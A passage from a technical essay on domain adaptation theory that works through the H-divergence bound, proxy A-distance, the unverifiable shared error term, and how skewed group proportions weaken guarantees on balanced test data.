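$$\text{err}(h)=\tfrac12\bigl(\Pr\nolimits_S[h=1]+1-\Pr\nolimits_T[h=1]\bigr),$$

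where the probabilities are frequencies in the samples. Rearranging gives $\Pr_T[h=1]-\Pr_S[h=1]=1-2\,\text{err}(h)$. The classifier with the lowest error is therefore the one with the largest difference, and the H-divergence is twice that difference. This is Lemma 2 of the journal version. It requires that $H$ contain the complement of each of its hypotheses, so that a set more common in the source counts as much as one more common in the target.

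If the best domain classifier has an error of 0.5, it does no better than guessing and the divergence is 0. An error of 0.25 gives a divergence of 1, and an error of 0.05 gives 1.8. The corrected bound halves the divergence, so these divergences add 0, 0.5 and 0.9 to the bound on the target error. A domain classifier that is right three times out of four is therefore enough to make the bound vacuous on a task with two equally common classes, where guessing also has an error of 0.5.

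The equal sample sizes matter because if nine tenths of the inputs came from the source, a classifier that always predicted "source" would have an error of 0.1, and the formula would give a divergence of 1.6 even for identical distributions.

The corrected bound uses the HΔH-divergence, so the search in step 3 should cover the disagreements between pairs of hypotheses in $H$. In the cow and camel photographs, no single hypothesis in $H$ beats chance as a domain classifier, but two of them disagree when the animal is on an unusual background, and labelling those photographs "test set" does beat chance. This rule is wrong on 5 per cent of the training photographs and 50 per cent of the test photographs, so its average error is 0.275 and the divergence is 0.9. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues searched through single linear classifiers instead, which can only make the result smaller.

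### The search for the best separator

Step 3 is easy for thresholds, because we can sort the inputs and try every cut-off. It becomes very hard with more features. A linear classifier on $d$ features separates the inputs with a plane (a hyperplane if $d$ is above 3), and the most direct method is to try a plane through every group of $d$ inputs. With a million inputs and 200 features, there are more than $10^{800}$ such groups.

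Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026) study the same search in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, under the name maximum halfspace discrepancy. For $n$ points in a fixed number of dimensions $d$, the known exact algorithms take time proportional to $n^d$. The paper proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better if it can only check which side of a plane a point lies on. Nearly all the known algorithms work this way.

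Finding the linear classifier that gets the most examples right is NP-hard when the number of features can grow. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Finding a nearly optimal classifier is hard too. Ben-David, Eiron and Long showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee even 415/418 of the largest possible number of correct answers. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues proved a much stronger result in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010). Even if a simple rule such as "feature 3 and feature 8 and not feature 11" is right on 99 per cent of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51 per cent.

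Such a rule is a linear classifier, so the true divergence in this case is at least 1.96. A method that reaches only 51 per cent accuracy would estimate it as 0.04. These are worst cases, and real data may be much easier. If some plane separates the two samples perfectly, fast algorithms will find it, but the problem becomes difficult when every plane misclassifies some points.

In practice, people minimise a surrogate, a penalty that is easier to minimise than the number of mistakes. A common one, the hinge loss, is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the plane by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the example falls short of that margin. The total penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a computer can reach the minimum by repeatedly moving downhill. But the plane with the lowest penalty may not be the one with the fewest mistakes.

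Suppose the inputs are sensor readings, and every source reading is 100. In the target, 90 per cent of the readings are 101 and the rest are 0 because the sensor failed. The rule "target if above 100.5" is wrong only on the failures, which make up 5 per cent of a balanced sample, so the divergence is 1.8. However, the failures are so far on the wrong side of this threshold that their hinge loss outweighs that of all the other readings. The classifier with the lowest hinge loss is instead "target if below 50", which classifies the failures correctly but misses every other target reading. Its error is 45 per cent, so the computed divergence is 0.2.

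A divergence computed this way is usually called the proxy A-distance. The trained classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the best one, so the proxy can't exceed the H-divergence between the samples, but it can be far below it. Such an underestimate can invalidate the upper bound on the target error, which holds only if the divergence term is large enough. A high proxy is good evidence that the domains differ, unless the classifier has just memorised the sample. A low one may mean that the domains are alike or that training failed to find the difference.

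Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this in 2006, writing that their approximation does not "provide us with a valid upper bound on the target error" but still gives useful insights. They were less consistent about its accuracy. In their discussion, they say that their experiments do not explore it, but in their conclusion they cite the same experiments as evidence that the approximation can be reasonable.

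### From the Wall Street Journal to biomedical abstracts

In those experiments, Ben-David and colleagues trained the part-of-speech tagger on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, or about 2,500 words. They trained the domain classifier on 500,000 unlabelled words from the newspaper and another 500,000 from the MEDLINE abstracts.

They compared three representations of a word in its context. The identity representation keeps the original three million binary features. The random projection replaces them with 200 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the features. Structural correspondence learning, which Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira had introduced the same year, also produces 200 numbers, but chooses the weights using unlabelled text. It picks "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains and describes every other feature by how often it occurs with each pivot. Words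 from the two domains that occur with similar pivots then get similar numbers, even if one is financial and the other medical.

| Representation | Training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The training loss is a Huber loss, another convex surrogate, on the labelled newspaper text. The target error is the fraction of words in the biomedical abstracts that the tagger mislabels, counting all parts of speech. The formula gives a domain classifier error of about 5 per cent of words with the identity representation and about 44 or 45 per cent with the other two.

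Structural correspondence learning has a low value in both middle columns and the lowest target error, as the theory suggests. The random projection makes the domains almost indistinguishable but destroys most of what the tagger needs, and it has by far the highest target error. The paper's text describes the error rates with the random projection as "much lower" than with the identity representation, but its table shows 56 per cent for the random projection and 25 per cent for the identity. Perhaps "lower" was a slip for "higher".

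The slip obscures the fact that the training loss and the proxy A-distance can't rank representations by themselves. If we add the training loss to the proxy A-distance, or to half of it, the random projection looks much better than the identity representation, yet its target error is more than twice as high. This is consistent with the bound, which also contains λ, because λ must be large for the random projection. Between the identity representation and structural correspondence learning, the proxy falls by almost 1.6, but the target error falls by only 3.7 percentage points.

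With three representations and one pair of domains, the experiment can't establish much more than that. Even the two low distances are less certain than they look, because the sampling margin computed earlier for this case (200 features and 500,000 words per domain) is 0.30, which is larger than either distance. That margin also assumes independent draws, and neighbouring words in a text aren't independent.

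### Product reviews

The journal version has a more varied test. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews of several kinds of product to predict whether a review was positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 or 2 stars). Each kind of product was a domain, with 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones, and clothing was always the target domain. The features were the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, which gives the classifiers a VC dimension of 1,601.

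Blitzer and colleagues had already reported distances from clothing of 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances in the 2007 version of the experiment. They computed each distance as 1 minus the average hinge loss of the domain classifier. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is never more than half the H-divergence between the samples, so the figures aren't on the same scale as those in the tagging table. The journal version describes the estimate as an application of Lemma 2, whose scale goes up to 2, but uses the same 0.715 for DVDs.

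In this experiment, the learner also had some labelled clothing reviews, and the question was how much weight to give them. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the target error and $1-\alpha$ the weight on the source error, and let $m_T$ and $m_S$ be the numbers of labelled reviews from each domain. With $\zeta$ for the estimated distance, Ben-David and colleagues approximated their bound by

$$f(\alpha)=\sqrt{1601\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}\right)}+(1-\alpha)\,\zeta.$$

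The square-root term accounts for having few examples, and the last term accounts for learning from the wrong domain. If the source data are unlimited, the formula becomes $\alpha\sqrt{1601/m_T}+(1-\alpha)\zeta$, which is a straight line in $\alpha$. Its lowest point is at $\alpha=1$ once $m_T$ exceeds $1601/\zeta^2$. For DVDs, this threshold is about 3,130 target reviews. Above it, the formula gives the lowest value when the DVD reviews are ignored, however many there are. For kitchen appliances, which are closer to clothing, the threshold is about 14,200.

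The measured errors followed the same pattern. More distant sources gave higher errors on clothing, and with more clothing reviews the best weight moved towards the target. The weight that minimised the formula also gave a low test error in each case. So the proxy helped predict which source would be more useful, at least for these four.

The estimate did not yield a guarantee, and Ben-David and colleagues didn't present it as one. They said that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and that for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half. They left λ out of the formula because they considered it negligible, and left out the sampling error of the divergence because the unlabelled samples were large. But by their Lemma 1, 5,000 reviews per domain and a VC dimension of 1,601 give a margin of 6.9 for that error, more than three times the largest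 possible divergence.

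## The shared error term and why it cannot be checked

In the product-review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues treated the shared error λ as negligible. They had labelled reviews from the target domain, so they could have tested this. Most people who use the bound have no target labels, so they can't tell whether λ is small.

λ is small only if the same hypothesis in $H$ does well on both the source and the target. Source labels are sometimes enough to show that λ is large. For example, if every hypothesis in $H$ gets at least 10 per cent of the source wrong, λ is at least 0.1. But no set of source labels can establish that λ is small, because $\varepsilon_T(h)$ depends on the target labels.

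With a thousand labelled target examples, a developer could find an upper limit for λ by adding the source and target errors of any one hypothesis. But the developer could also use those examples to measure the trained classifier's target error directly, to within 4.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and would then no longer need the bound.

### A large λ with nothing else wrong

In the spam filter example, suppose the input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for both the old users and the new one. For the old users, everything below 0.5 is spam. The new user gets less spam, and their correct cut-off is 0.2.

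A filter with its cut-off at 0.5 makes no mistakes on the source. The divergence is 0 for any hypothesis class, because the source and target inputs have the same distribution. Yet the filter gets 30 per cent of the new user's mail wrong. The source and target errors add up to 0.3 for every cut-off between 0.2 and 0.5, and to more for any other cut-off, so λ is 0.3. The bound is 0 + 0 + 0.3, which equals the filter's error on the new user's mail.

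If the new user's labels were the reverse of the old users', the target error and λ would both be 1. An unlabelled sample of the new user's mail would look the same whether or not the labels were reversed.

### Which assumptions are enough

Covariate shift rules out these examples because it requires an input to have the same label in both domains. But *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that assuming covariate shift can't replace assuming a small λ.

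"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers three assumptions: a small HΔH-divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift. The learner gets labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and may use any algorithm. It succeeds if its target error is close to the lowest achievable in $H$. The bound implies that the first two assumptions together are enough. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

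An example with 2,000 points on a line shows why covariate shift can't replace a small λ. The source is uniform over the odd-numbered points, the target is uniform over the even-numbered points, and $H$ is the class of thresholds. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive points, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.001. All source points have label 0. The target points all have label 0 in one version and label 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no point belongs to both domains.

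The learner receives the same data in both versions. A classifier that gets a fraction $e$ of the target wrong in one version gets $1-e$ wrong in the other, so its error is at least one half in one of them. A better algorithm or a larger sample doesn't change this. Because λ is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, no procedure can estimate λ from such data.

The labels in this example are artificial, but the lack of shared inputs is common. Two collections of photographs rarely contain the same image, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that almost any labelling is then consistent with covariate shift. In practice, adaptation often works because similar inputs tend to have the same label, whereas in the second version of the example every point's neighbours have the opposite label. The theorem shows only that a guarantee needs some assumption about the target labels beyond covariate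 shift.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) describes a recent approach that lets the learner reject a target sample that fails a test designed for the hypothesis class. The test can detect a large divergence, but it uses only the target inputs, so it can't tell the two versions apart.

### When reweighting makes things worse

A small λ and covariate shift together aren't enough either if the divergence is large. The proof builds on two examples about reweighting. Reweighting means weighting the source examples so that their inputs resemble the target inputs, then training on the weighted data.

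Suppose the source mail is uniform between 0 and 1. It is spam below 0.85, legitimate from 0.85 to 0.95, and spam again above 0.95, where the messages copy the recipient's own words. All of the new user's mail falls above 0.95. On the unweighted source, the best cut-off is 0.85, which misses the spam above 0.95, or 5 per cent of all the mail. A cut-off of 1 would misclassify the 10 per cent that is legitimate. Reweighting puts all the weight on mail above 0.95, and the best cut-off becomes 1.

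Reweighting lowers the target error from 1 to 0 if the new user's mail is spam, but raises it from 0 to 1 if the mail is legitimate. The learner has the same data in both cases, and λ is small in both, at 0.1 for spam and 0.05 for legitimate mail.

In the second case, the same input has different labels for old and new users, which violates the covariate shift assumption. To restore it, Ben-David and colleagues replace the range above 0.95 with alternating source and target points, as in the earlier example. Each input then has only one label, and the learner still can't tell the cases apart. Reweighting is sound when the domains share inputs and label them the same way, and there are enough source examples where the target inputs lie, but unlabelled target data can't confirm that the labels match.

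### Making the domains look alike

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues justified with the 2006 theorem, is designed to reduce the source error and the divergence together. It trains three networks: an encoder that turns each input into features, a label classifier that predicts the source labels from these features, and a domain classifier that predicts whether the features came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the encoder so that the label classifier's error falls and the domain classifier's error rises. It leaves out λ because there are no target labels with which to estimate it.

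The bound assumes a fixed representation, but here training changes the representation, and λ changes with it. Let $H$ contain every combination of an available encoder with an available label classifier. Choosing one encoder leaves only part of $H$. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) showed in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that λ can then only rise or stay the same, because it is a minimum over hypotheses. The divergence can only fall or stay the same, because it is a maximum over pairs of hypotheses.

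For the cow and camel photographs and the class of four hypotheses, λ was 0 and half the HΔH-divergence was 0.45. An encoder that keeps only the background reduces the divergence to 0, because grass is equally common in both sets. But the best remaining hypothesis is then the background rule, which has an error of 0.05 on the training set and 0.5 on the test set, so λ rises to 0.55.

An encoder that keeps only the animal also brings the divergence to 0, but leaves λ at 0. The adversarial training objective is lower for this encoder only because its source error is 5 points lower. If the training photographs show no animals on unusual backgrounds, the objective is the same for both encoders. Johansson and colleagues give a similar example in which the target contains only the combinations missing from the source, and one encoder leads to a target error of 0 while the other leads to an error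 of 1.

Alignment can also create a conflict between labels where there was none. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example in which the source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either domain, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals.

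Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can separate them. But the points with label 1 are in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Whatever label a classifier assigns to a given point, it is wrong in exactly one domain. Its source and target errors therefore add up to 1, so λ is 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets the whole target wrong.

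A different encoder that replaced each target input $x$ with $2-x$ would align the domains equally well, and the labels would agree. Without target labels, we cannot tell which encoder is right.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a bound that replaces λ with the average disagreement between the labelling functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ and keeps a divergence based on disagreements within $H$. Under covariate shift the new term is 0, and they conclude that low source error and similar input distributions are then enough for low target error. This conflicts with the impossibility theorem, and the 2,000 points are a counterexample. When all target points have label 1, the hypothesis that always answers 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, but the proposed bound is 0.001. The bound holds if $f_S$ and $f_T$ belong to $H$, but their theorem omits this condition.

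### When the label proportions differ

In the interval example, half of each domain has label 1. If the label proportions differ between domains, perfect alignment causes errors no matter which encoder achieves it. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source that is half cats and half dogs and a target that is three-quarters cats. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier predicts "cat" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts "cat" for half of the target, so it gets at least a quarter of the target wrong.

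More generally, let $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ be the proportions of label 1, and suppose the classifier predicts label 1 with frequency $p$ in both domains. Its source error is at least $|p-\rho_S|$ and its target error at least $|p-\rho_T|$, so

$$\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\ge|\rho_S-\rho_T|.$$

This holds for every classifier that uses the aligned features, so λ is also at least $|\rho_S-\rho_T|$. If the minority group in the running case is a class that makes up 5 per cent of the training data and half of the test data, the training and test errors add up to at least 0.45. With perfect alignment, a classifier that makes no mistakes in training could do little better than chance on the balanced test.

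Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers partial alignment. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions,

$$\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\ge\tfrac12\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\bigr)^2,$$

where $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the features. The proof goes from the source labels to the source predictions, from there to the target predictions, and finally to the target labels. The first and last steps are each no longer than the square root of the error in that domain. The middle step is no longer than the distance between the features, because the classifier computes its predictions from them.

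For the 5 and 50 per cent proportions under perfect alignment, this formula gives a lower bound of 0.10, while the counting argument gives 0.45. The counting argument also extends to partial alignment if we subtract the total variation distance between the feature distributions from its bound. In the cow and camel photographs, half of each set shows cows, so both lower bounds are 0. Alignment need not do harm there, though the aligned features may still capture the background.

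Experiments support the argument about proportions. Wu and colleagues generated artificial data with balanced classes in the source and a 10 to 90 split in the target. Training on the source alone gave a target accuracy of 89 per cent, and domain-adversarial training lowered it to 59 per cent. When the target was balanced too, accuracy with domain-adversarial training exceeded 99 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on three datasets of digit images with somewhat different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits their theory, but other effects of long training could also cause it.

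Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from the target and found that domain-adversarial networks got steadily worse. When they kept the encoder fixed and trained a new label classifier on target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features therefore still contained the information needed for the target, even though the classifier trained on the source misclassified target examples. This can happen even when λ is large, because λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both domains.

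### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues propose aligning the features only partly. They limit the density ratio, the target probability of a feature value divided by its source probability, to $1+\beta$. The target features must then fall where there are source features, but the proportions may differ. A limit of 1.5 is enough for the cats and dogs, but a class that grows from 5 per cent of the source to 50 per cent of the target needs a limit of 10.

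A higher limit loosens the bound on the target error. If the source and target labels agree in the feature space, the target error is at most $(1+\beta)\,\varepsilon_S(h)$, so with a limit of $1+\beta = 10$, a source error of 1 per cent allows a target error of up to 10 per cent.

They tested the idea on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target, and the last column is for a version of their method with a limit of 5.

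| Source and target | Digits in the target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |

Domain-adversarial training helped when the target contained all ten digits, but did worse than source-only training in three of the four cases with half the digits missing. The relaxed version could do better than source-only training in every row, but this depended on the limit. With a limit of 3, its accuracy on digits 5–9 from MNIST to USPS was 48.7 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for source-only training. A developer without target labels can't measure which limit works best.

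Relaxed alignment also allows an encoder to place target cats among source dogs. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones. A continuous encoder can't split a connected cluster between two regions with a gap between them, so the large cats must end up with the medium-sized ones. Unlike an assumption about λ, this one doesn't depend on which encoder training finds, but it does depend on the target labels, so we can't verify it with unlabelled data.

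Johansson and colleagues offer a bound that uses reweighting where source examples are plentiful and adds a penalty only where they are scarce. The bound has no λ, but it includes a term, which they describe as unobservable, for the information the encoder loses.

### Alignment within each class

Another reply is to align the domains separately for each label, so that cats in the source look like cats in the target, even if the proportion of cats differs. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). If it holds, a classifier has the same error on each class in both domains. Its overall error in each domain is a weighted average of these class errors, so the source and target errors add up to at most twice the worst class error on the source. Source labels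 are enough to estimate this worst class error.

Aligning the classes directly would require target labels, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate how much more or less common each class is in the target than in the source, using the classifier's mistakes on the source and the frequencies of its predictions on the target. They then reweight the source classes to match these estimates and align the target features with the reweighted source features. They report that this improved three existing methods, most when the label proportions differed greatly.

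Matching the reweighted features guarantees generalized label shift only under a further condition. One such condition is that the feature space divides into one region per class, each containing all the source and target examples of that class. Matching alone fails in the interval example of Zhao and colleagues. The classes there are equally common in both domains, so all the estimated weights are 1. The features match perfectly and the source error is 0, but the target error is 1.

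### λ for a mixture of groups

For skewed training data, λ depends on whether one rule works for all groups. Let $e_{\text{maj}}(h)$ and $e_{\text{min}}(h)$ be the errors of $h$ on the majority and minority groups. With a minority share of 5 per cent in the source and 50 per cent in the target, adding the source and target errors gives

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\bigl(1.45\,e_{\text{maj}}(h)+0.55\,e_{\text{min}}(h)\bigr).$$

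If the groups share a labelling rule and $H$ contains it, λ is 0 whatever the group proportions are. For the photographs, the rule that looks only at the animal makes λ 0. The whole effect of the skew then appears in the divergence term, which depends on how much the group proportions change.

λ is positive when the groups need different rules and no hypothesis in $H$ can apply both. Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness from a blood test whose readings have the same distribution in both groups. For a fifth of the readings, the correct diagnosis depends on the group, which the classifier doesn't know. The divergence is 0. The majority's rule has a source error of 0.01 and a target error of 0.1. λ is 0.11, so the bound is 0.12.

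If the classifier also receives the group as an input, $H$ can include a rule that treats the groups differently, and λ falls to 0. But the divergence rises because the classifier can now distinguish the groups. If $H$ contains only this rule and the majority's rule, half the HΔH-divergence is 0.09, and the bound for the majority's rule is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.1, which equals its target error.

λ is easier to check for groups than for domains in general, provided that the training examples have group labels and the distribution within each group really does stay the same. The developer can then estimate both group errors from held-out training data. With 500 held-out minority examples, the estimate of $e_{\text{min}}$ for a fixed hypothesis is within 6.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The average of the two group errors also gives the error on the balanced test, without any bound.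 If nobody recorded the groups, the developer can estimate neither.

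## From a skewed training set to a weaker guarantee on balanced data

The group errors $e_{\text{maj}}$ and $e_{\text{min}}$ belong to one particular classifier. The skewed-data argument is about every classifier in $H$ at once, and it uses only the group proportions and a measure of how different the groups look to $H$. In full, it runs as follows:

1. For every hypothesis in $H$, the target error is at most the source error plus half the HΔH-divergence plus λ.
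2. The minority group makes up a share π of the training distribution, with π below ½, and half of the test distribution. The distribution within each group is the same in both.
3. Some pair of hypotheses in $H$ disagrees more often on one group than on the other.
4. λ is small.
5. Therefore a model trained on the skewed data has a higher upper bound on its balanced test error than a model with the same training error that learned from balanced data, and this bound rises as π falls.

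### The divergence between two mixtures

Write $P_{\text{maj}}$ and $P_{\text{min}}$ for the distributions of the two groups. The training and test distributions are

$$P_S=(1-\pi)P_{\text{maj}}+\pi P_{\text{min}},\qquad P_T=\tfrac12P_{\text{maj}}+\tfrac12P_{\text{min}}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$P_T-P_S=\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)\bigl(P_{\text{min}}-P_{\text{maj}}\bigr).$$

So the probability of any event changes between training and test by $\tfrac12-\pi$ times the difference between the groups. This holds in particular for the event that two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$ disagree. The factor $\tfrac12-\pi$ is the same for every pair, so the pair that best separates the groups also best separates training from test. Let $D$ (without a subscript) be half the HΔH-divergence between the two groups, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

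$$\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P_S,P_T)=\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)D,$$

and the corrected theorem becomes

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)D+\lambda.$$

The table gives the middle term for groups that $H$ can separate perfectly ($D=1$) and for groups that look much alike to it ($D=0.2$).

| Minority share π | Term for $D=1$ | Term for $D=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
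| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.098 |

Because the term is a product, it is nonzero only when the training set is skewed and classifiers in $H$ can detect a difference between the groups. A training set with 1 per cent minority examples has no divergence penalty if those classifiers cannot tell the groups apart, and a balanced training set has none however different the groups are.

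A developer whose training examples have group labels can estimate $D$ the same way as for domains, using the two groups in place of source and target. If the best disagreement set puts 40 per cent of the examples in the wrong group, $D$ is 0.2.

The divergence term depends on the minority's share of the training data, not on the number of minority examples. For $D=1$, it is 0.45 whether the 5 per cent comes to 500 photographs or 500,000. With no minority examples it would be 0.5, only 0.05 higher, even though a learner with 500 minority examples may be in a far better position than one with none.

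### The exact gap

For a given classifier, the same subtraction yields the true difference between its test and training errors:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)-\varepsilon_S(h)=\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)\bigl(e_{\text{min}}(h)-e_{\text{maj}}(h)\bigr).$$

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority, and π is 0.05. Its source error is 2.4 per cent and its error on the balanced test is 6 per cent. The gap is 0.45 × 0.08, or 3.6 points. With $D=1$ and λ = 0, the bound allows a gap of up to 45 points, because it must also hold for a classifier that gets all of the majority right and all of the minority wrong, as the background rule does in the cow and camel photographs.

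The exact formula also leads to a slightly better bound. Apply the corrected theorem to the groups themselves, with the majority as source and the minority as target. It says that $e_{\text{min}}(h)$ exceeds $e_{\text{maj}}(h)$ by at most $D+\lambda_g$, where $\lambda_g$ is the smallest sum of the two group errors that a single hypothesis achieves. Therefore

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi\bigr)(D+\lambda_g).$$

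This bound is never larger than the earlier one, because the skew factor now multiplies the shared error as well. In the blood-test example, where the groups have identical readings but need different diagnoses for a fifth of them, $D$ is 0 and $\lambda_g$ is 0.2. The majority's rule has a source error of 0.01, so the new bound is 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is exactly the rule's target error. The standard bound was 0.12.

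### More than two groups

With several groups, some gain weight between training and test and others lose it. The total gain equals the total loss, and both equal the total variation distance between the two sets of group weights:

$$\tau=\tfrac12\sum_k\bigl|\pi_k^T-\pi_k^S\bigr|.$$

Let $P_+$ be the mixture of the gaining groups, each weighted in proportion to its gain, and let $P_-$ be the mixture of the losing groups, each weighted in proportion to its loss. Then $P_T-P_S=\tau(P_+-P_-)$, so the divergence term is τ times half the HΔH-divergence between $P_+$ and $P_-$. With two groups and a balanced test, τ is $\tfrac12-\pi$.

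In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, two groups each fall from 45 per cent of the training data to 25 per cent of the test data, and two each rise from 5 to 25 per cent, so τ is 0.4. With more groups, τ can exceed one half. For example, if one group makes up 91 per cent of the training data, nine others make up 1 per cent each, and all ten have equal weight in the test, τ is 0.81.

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the related fact that two mixtures of the same distributions are never farther apart than the most distant pair among those distributions. The formula with τ is sharper because it also accounts for how much the weights change.

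### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. If it changes, each group's shift adds at most half its size to the divergence term, because each group makes up half of the test. For example, if the majority stays the same but two hypotheses disagree 20 percentage points more often on the test minority than on the training minority, the divergence term can rise by up to 0.1.

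This assumption is least secure for rare groups, according to Jamal, Brown and colleagues (2020) in *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective*. They study image collections in which a few classes have most of the examples. Such a collection may contain many varied photographs of dogs but only a few unrepresentative ones of the king eider, a sea duck. Jamal and colleagues describe this as a change in $P(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images within the class. But if the few photographs are a random sample of all king eiders, the distribution is the same and the problem is sampling error, which belongs in another term of the bound. If the photographs all come from one lake in one season, the distribution has changed and the mixture formula no longer holds.

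Medical data often break the assumption. *Addressing Domain Shift via Imbalance-Aware Domain Adaptation in Embryo Development Assessment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes embryo images from several kinds of microscope. Blastocysts, which are embryos about five or six days after fertilisation, make up 28.9 per cent of the images from clinical time-lapse systems and 81.2 per cent of those from portable microscopes. Image quality within each class also differs between microscopes.

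The argument also requires λ to be small. If one hypothesis in $H$ is right about both groups, as in the photograph example, λ is small whatever the minority share.

Finally, every test group should occur in the training data. The divergence formula still works if a group is missing, but the training labels then contain no information about errors on that group, so the developer can't check λ. Reweighting can't restore a group with no examples. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) criticizes worst-case bounds of this kind as "intractable without strong assumptions on what is observable". Group labels and stable groups are strong assumptions in this sense.

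### Skew in attributes, classes and combinations

Suppose first that the groups differ in an attribute, such as the language of an email, and that spam is equally common in both languages. $D$ then depends on which features the classifiers use. If they use only a single number with nearly the same distribution in both languages, $D$ is close to 0. If $H$ contains a rule that identifies the language and a rule that always gives the same answer, $D$ is 1, because the two rules disagree on every email in one language and on none in the other. λ can still be 0 if the same rule for spam works in both languages.

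If the groups are the classes, the bound behaves strangely. Suppose that $H$ contains the hypothesis that always predicts the majority class. A classifier $h$ disagrees with it wherever $h$ predicts the minority class, which happens on a fraction $1-e_{\text{min}}(h)$ of the minority and $e_{\text{maj}}(h)$ of the majority. Therefore

$$D\ge1-e_{\text{maj}}(h)-e_{\text{min}}(h).$$

A hypothesis with an error of 2 per cent on each class makes $D$ at least 0.96. The divergence term grows as the classes become easier to tell apart, and λ is large when they can't be told apart. The two terms add up to at least $\tfrac12-\pi$, so with a minority class of 5 per cent, the bound is at least 0.45 for every hypothesis, including a perfect one. It has to be that large because it must also hold for the hypothesis that always predicts the majority class, whose error is 0.05 in training and 0.5 on the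 balanced test.

Class skew can also distort a divergence estimate computed from small batches. *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) splits the HΔH-divergence between two batches into a part from the classes they share and a part from classes found in only one of them. If the minority class makes up 5 per cent of the training data, a random batch of 32 training examples has a 19 per cent chance of containing no minority example. A domain classifier can then separate the batches by class, even if each class looks the same in both domains.

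When the skew is in combinations of class and attribute, as in the photographs, the classes and the attributes may each be balanced on their own. Real datasets can combine this with class skew. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) points out that in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, hair colour is correlated with gender and the hair-colour classes are also unequal in size.

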